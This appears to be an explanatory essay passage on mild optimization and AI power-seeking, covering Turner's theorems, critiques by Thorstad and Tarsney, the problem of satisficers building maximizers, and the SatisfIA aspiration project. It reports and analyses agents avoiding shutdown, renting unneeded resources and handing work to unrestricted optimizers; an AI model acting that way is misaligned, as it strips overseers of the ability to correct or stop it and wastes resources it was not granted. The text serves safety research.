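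The 90% is made up, but many acceptable plans might share this fault because spare computers protect against breakdowns. If each computer fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a plan with one computer succeeds 99% of the time and a plan with two succeeds 99.99% of the time. With a threshold of 99.9%, every acceptable plan rents spares, much as every near-optimal design in some energy models needs wind power. There are also more ways to divide the work among a dozen computers than to do it on one, so a planner looking for dissimilar plans may find most of them among those that rent many computers.

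### Why more options attract more goals

AI researcher Alexander Turner has studied this tendency mathematically. In 2021 Turner and four colleagues defined an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their formula as

power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

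Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V*(*s*) is the total reward from the best course of action starting there, and *γ* is the weight on each step relative to the one before. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals, states with more options give more power and the best policy tends to keep options open. Being shut down leaves no options, so for most goals the best policy tends to avoid it.

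That result covered only agents that maximize, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to many other decision rules. In the cases relevant here, a rule takes a goal, written as a utility for each outcome, and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes *A* to a set *B* if some way of swapping utilities between outcomes turns every goal under which the agent favors *A* into one under which it favors *B*.

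If *n* different swaps do this and never produce the same goal twice, then among all rearrangements of any goal, at least *n* times as many favor *B* as favor *A*. This follows by counting, because each goal that favors *A* has *n* partners that favor *B*, and no two goals that favor *A* share a partner.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible goals. Death ranks first in two of them, second in two and last in two. The table shows the chance that the player survives under four decision rules.

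| Decision rule | Death ranks first | Death ranks second | Death ranks last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5, uniform base distribution | 33% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Random choice among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Random choice among all outcomes | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Under the threshold rule, two goals favor survival, four are tied and none favors death. (A caption in the paper says that two thirds of the goals favor survival under this rule, but the paper's own numbers give one third.)

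The averages are the same because each rule depends only on utilities, so swapping two outcomes' utilities also swaps their chances of being chosen. Averaged over all six goals, each outcome is therefore equally likely, and two of the three outcomes involve survival. With ten outcomes, nine of which need extra resources, the average chance of taking those resources is 90% for any such rule that always chooses something. Milder optimization changes which goals lead to taking the resources, but not the average chance of taking them.

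The threshold rule can even make matters worse for a particular goal, because random choice favors kinds of outcome that are numerous. If the best outcome is the one that needs no extra options, a maximizer chooses it every time, while the threshold rule chooses it only half the time.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, random choice above a threshold, soft selection, the best of several uniform draws, and an agent that deliberately picks the worst outcome. The result requires the larger set to contain *n* copies of the smaller one, meaning that *n* swaps must each carry the smaller set onto a different part of the larger one without changing the full list of options.

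All these rules choose an outcome and then reliably bring it about, whereas a player who presses buttons at random in Pac-Man soon dies. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The four-step procedure is like driving to a random destination, because every plan on its shortlist is supposed to work.

### How far the count predicts behavior

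A trained system may be unable to reach the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with many rooms. Far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player has left the first room, so leaving is the better choice for most goals about the final screen. But DQN, a learning method from 2015, explored too poorly to leave, whatever reward it received for collecting items. Go-Explore, a later method that solved the game, can probably be steered toward many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally easier to redirect in this way, which would make weak systems a poor guide to stronger ones. They also note that a trained system need not pursue the reward used to train it.

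Thorstad's more basic objection is that the theorems count rearrangements of a goal, but training doesn't make every rearrangement equally likely. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The two values could in theory have been swapped, but it doesn't follow that this person nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options produces many more criminal rearrangements without making crime more likely.

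Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the options are described. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Dreamland can offer more options than the rest of the world, so the theorems imply that most goals favor entering it. Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, in which case counting options doesn't predict what it will do.

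The first criticism is weaker against an agent that draws evenly from acceptable plans, because the number of plans of each kind then determines how likely that kind is to be drawn. The Dreamland criticism still applies. If the overnight analysis has one modest plan and nine greedy ones, a designer could list 81 trivial variants of the modest plan and cut the chance of drawing a greedy one to 10%. A dissimilarity rule that treats the variants as one plan would raise that chance back to 90%.

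Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this fact often predicts little about what an agent will do, because its options can't always be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, so these conclusions may not hold for one that samples among plans. But they suggest that the worry about power-seeking is more serious for an agent running a large organization than for one renting computers overnight.

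### A plan to build a stronger optimizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a different objection, that a plan may consist of building a stronger optimizer or becoming one. Arbital's *Other-izing* applies this argument to a satisficer that approves any policy with an expected score of at least *θ*. If the satisficer expects a maximizing version of itself to score at least *θ*, it will approve turning into that version.

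Arbital calls a decision rule reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would approve of building another agent with the same rule. The rule is reflectively stable if the agent wants to keep it, both in itself and in the agents it builds. A satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it approves of both satisficers and maximizers. An agent that replaces its policy only with a better one has the same weakness, because the better policy may be to become a maximizer. Arbital describes finding a stable rule that suits an agent with limited computing power as an open problem.

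The new optimizer could be a single step in a plan. Arbital notes that many steps in a plan or a chain of reasoning could as easily take the highest-ranked option as a random good one. Five dissimilar plans for the overnight analysis might all use the same program to find the cheapest computers, and drawing one plan at random would leave that step in place. A ban on optimizers would be hard to write, since even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a target. Limiting effort doesn't solve the problem either, because building a maximizer may be less work than doing the job. Arbital suggests that the agent could be allowed to build another agent as mild as itself.

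A quantilizer isn't fully stable either, since it is unlikely to choose plans that hand the job to an unrestricted optimizer only if they are rare enough in its base distribution. Suppose one ordinary software solution in a thousand does this, and these solutions get the highest scores. A 0.01-quantilizer then chooses one of them 10% of the time. Over twenty such tasks, it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once. The optimizer it sets up can then choose later plans without any cap on amplification.

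### Making resource grabs rare, or measuring them

Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers requires a uniform base distribution, and a distribution of human plans is far from uniform. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how often people choose them. If one human plan in a thousand takes resources it doesn't need, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most 1% of the time, whatever its goal.

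This reply works best for extreme behavior. Most people want money and few rob banks, as Thorstad observes, so theft should be rare among human plans, but ordinary over-ordering won't be. If a fifth of human plans include renting spare computers and those plans have the highest scores, a 0.2-quantilizer will always rent spares.

Another reply is to include resource use in the plan distance. If the rule sorts plans into "no extra computers" and "extra computers", requires one of each, and picks between them with equal probability, the chosen plan takes extra computers 50% of the time instead of 90%. A more detailed measure can undo some of this gain. With four categories (none, a few, a dozen and hundreds), three of the four plans take extra computers, so the chance rises to 75%. A planner that can measure resource use would do better to reject plans that use too much.

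Designers may not know which resources to watch. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) offers a more general measure called attainable utility preservation. The agent gets a reward for its task and a penalty for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking a machine lowers that ability and renting a hundred computers raises it, so both should incur a penalty. In small grid worlds, the method made agents more cautious even when Turner generated the other goals at random. It also reduced side effects without hurting task performance in more complex simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Turner does not claim that it reliably prevents an agent from seeking power.

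A planner could use such a penalty to filter plans before the random draw. Rejecting plans whose penalty exceeds a threshold would probably be safer than minimizing the penalty. Arbital warns that an agent trying to reduce its impact to zero may find strange ways to do so, especially if the measure has a flaw.

### Aspirations instead of a score to maximize

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals are constraints, called aspirations, rather than scores to maximize. In the simplest version, the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, such as three apples. A satisficer only has to reach a threshold, so it could still maximize.

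Hitting an average isn't enough for safety. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could toss a suitably weighted coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithm uses intermediate actions instead:

1. For every state and action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that later behavior could achieve.
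2. Give each available action its own aspiration, which is the achievable total closest to the current aspiration.
3. Pick one action whose aspiration is no higher than the current one and another whose aspiration is no lower.
4. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current aspiration.
5. After seeing the result, set the next aspiration at the same relative position in the new state's range, and repeat.

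In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent can walk to a market, take public transport that arrives in time with probability two thirds, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three or six apples. The expected total can therefore be anywhere from 3 to 6 if it walks, and from 2 to 4 if it takes public transport. Suppose the aspiration is 3. If the agent walks, 3 is the bottom of the range, so it buys three apples. If it takes public transport, 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, so its aspiration at the market is halfway between 3 and 6, and it tosses a coin to decide between three apples and six. The average is three apples either way, but an agent that takes public transport brings home zero, three or six apples with equal probability.

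SatisfIA proves that its algorithm meets any achievable aspiration in expectation if the agent's model of the world is correct. Usually only one or a few policies maximize a score, but many can meet an aspiration, and even more can if the target is an interval. The project aims to use this freedom to select safer actions, using criteria such as how much an action changes the world or how much disorder it would enable the agent to cause. If most acceptable plans share a danger, selecting by such criteria is better than choosing among the plans with equal probability, provided that the criteria detect the danger.

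*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, a user can ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. With two quantities, the program finds three reference policies whose expected totals form a triangle that overlaps the set of acceptable totals. At each step, it shifts and shrinks that set to keep it within what the agent can still achieve. It then mixes a freely chosen action with others that correct the average, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as it can. In numerical tests, preparation time for a task grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

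A user could include the number of rented computers among the quantities. But the guarantee covers only averages, so a limit of 10 computers would still allow a 1% chance of renting 1,000.

The simple safety criteria did badly in a worked example. An agent had a week to end up with 14 apples and could harvest or eat at most six a day. When SatisfIA tried keeping the aspiration near the middle of the achievable range, the agent harvested the maximum on each of the first two days. Under a criterion that favored moderate daily changes, the agent did nothing for four days and then had to harvest the maximum on the last two. When the two criteria were added together, it still harvested six apples on the first day. SatisfIA attributes these results to the criteria looking only one step ahead and is working on others that look further. It also advises against strictly minimizing any combination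 of criteria, because the combination would be another imperfect score to optimize.

The design requires a fixed, hand-written decision algorithm separate from the agent's model of the world, which rules out a single neural network that both predicts and decides. The design also doesn't yet answer Yudkowsky's objection. An agent that got its three apples by setting up a maximizer would still have met its aspiration. SatisfIA acknowledges that an agent might get others to maximize on its behalf, and says that a rule against this is beyond the project's current scope.
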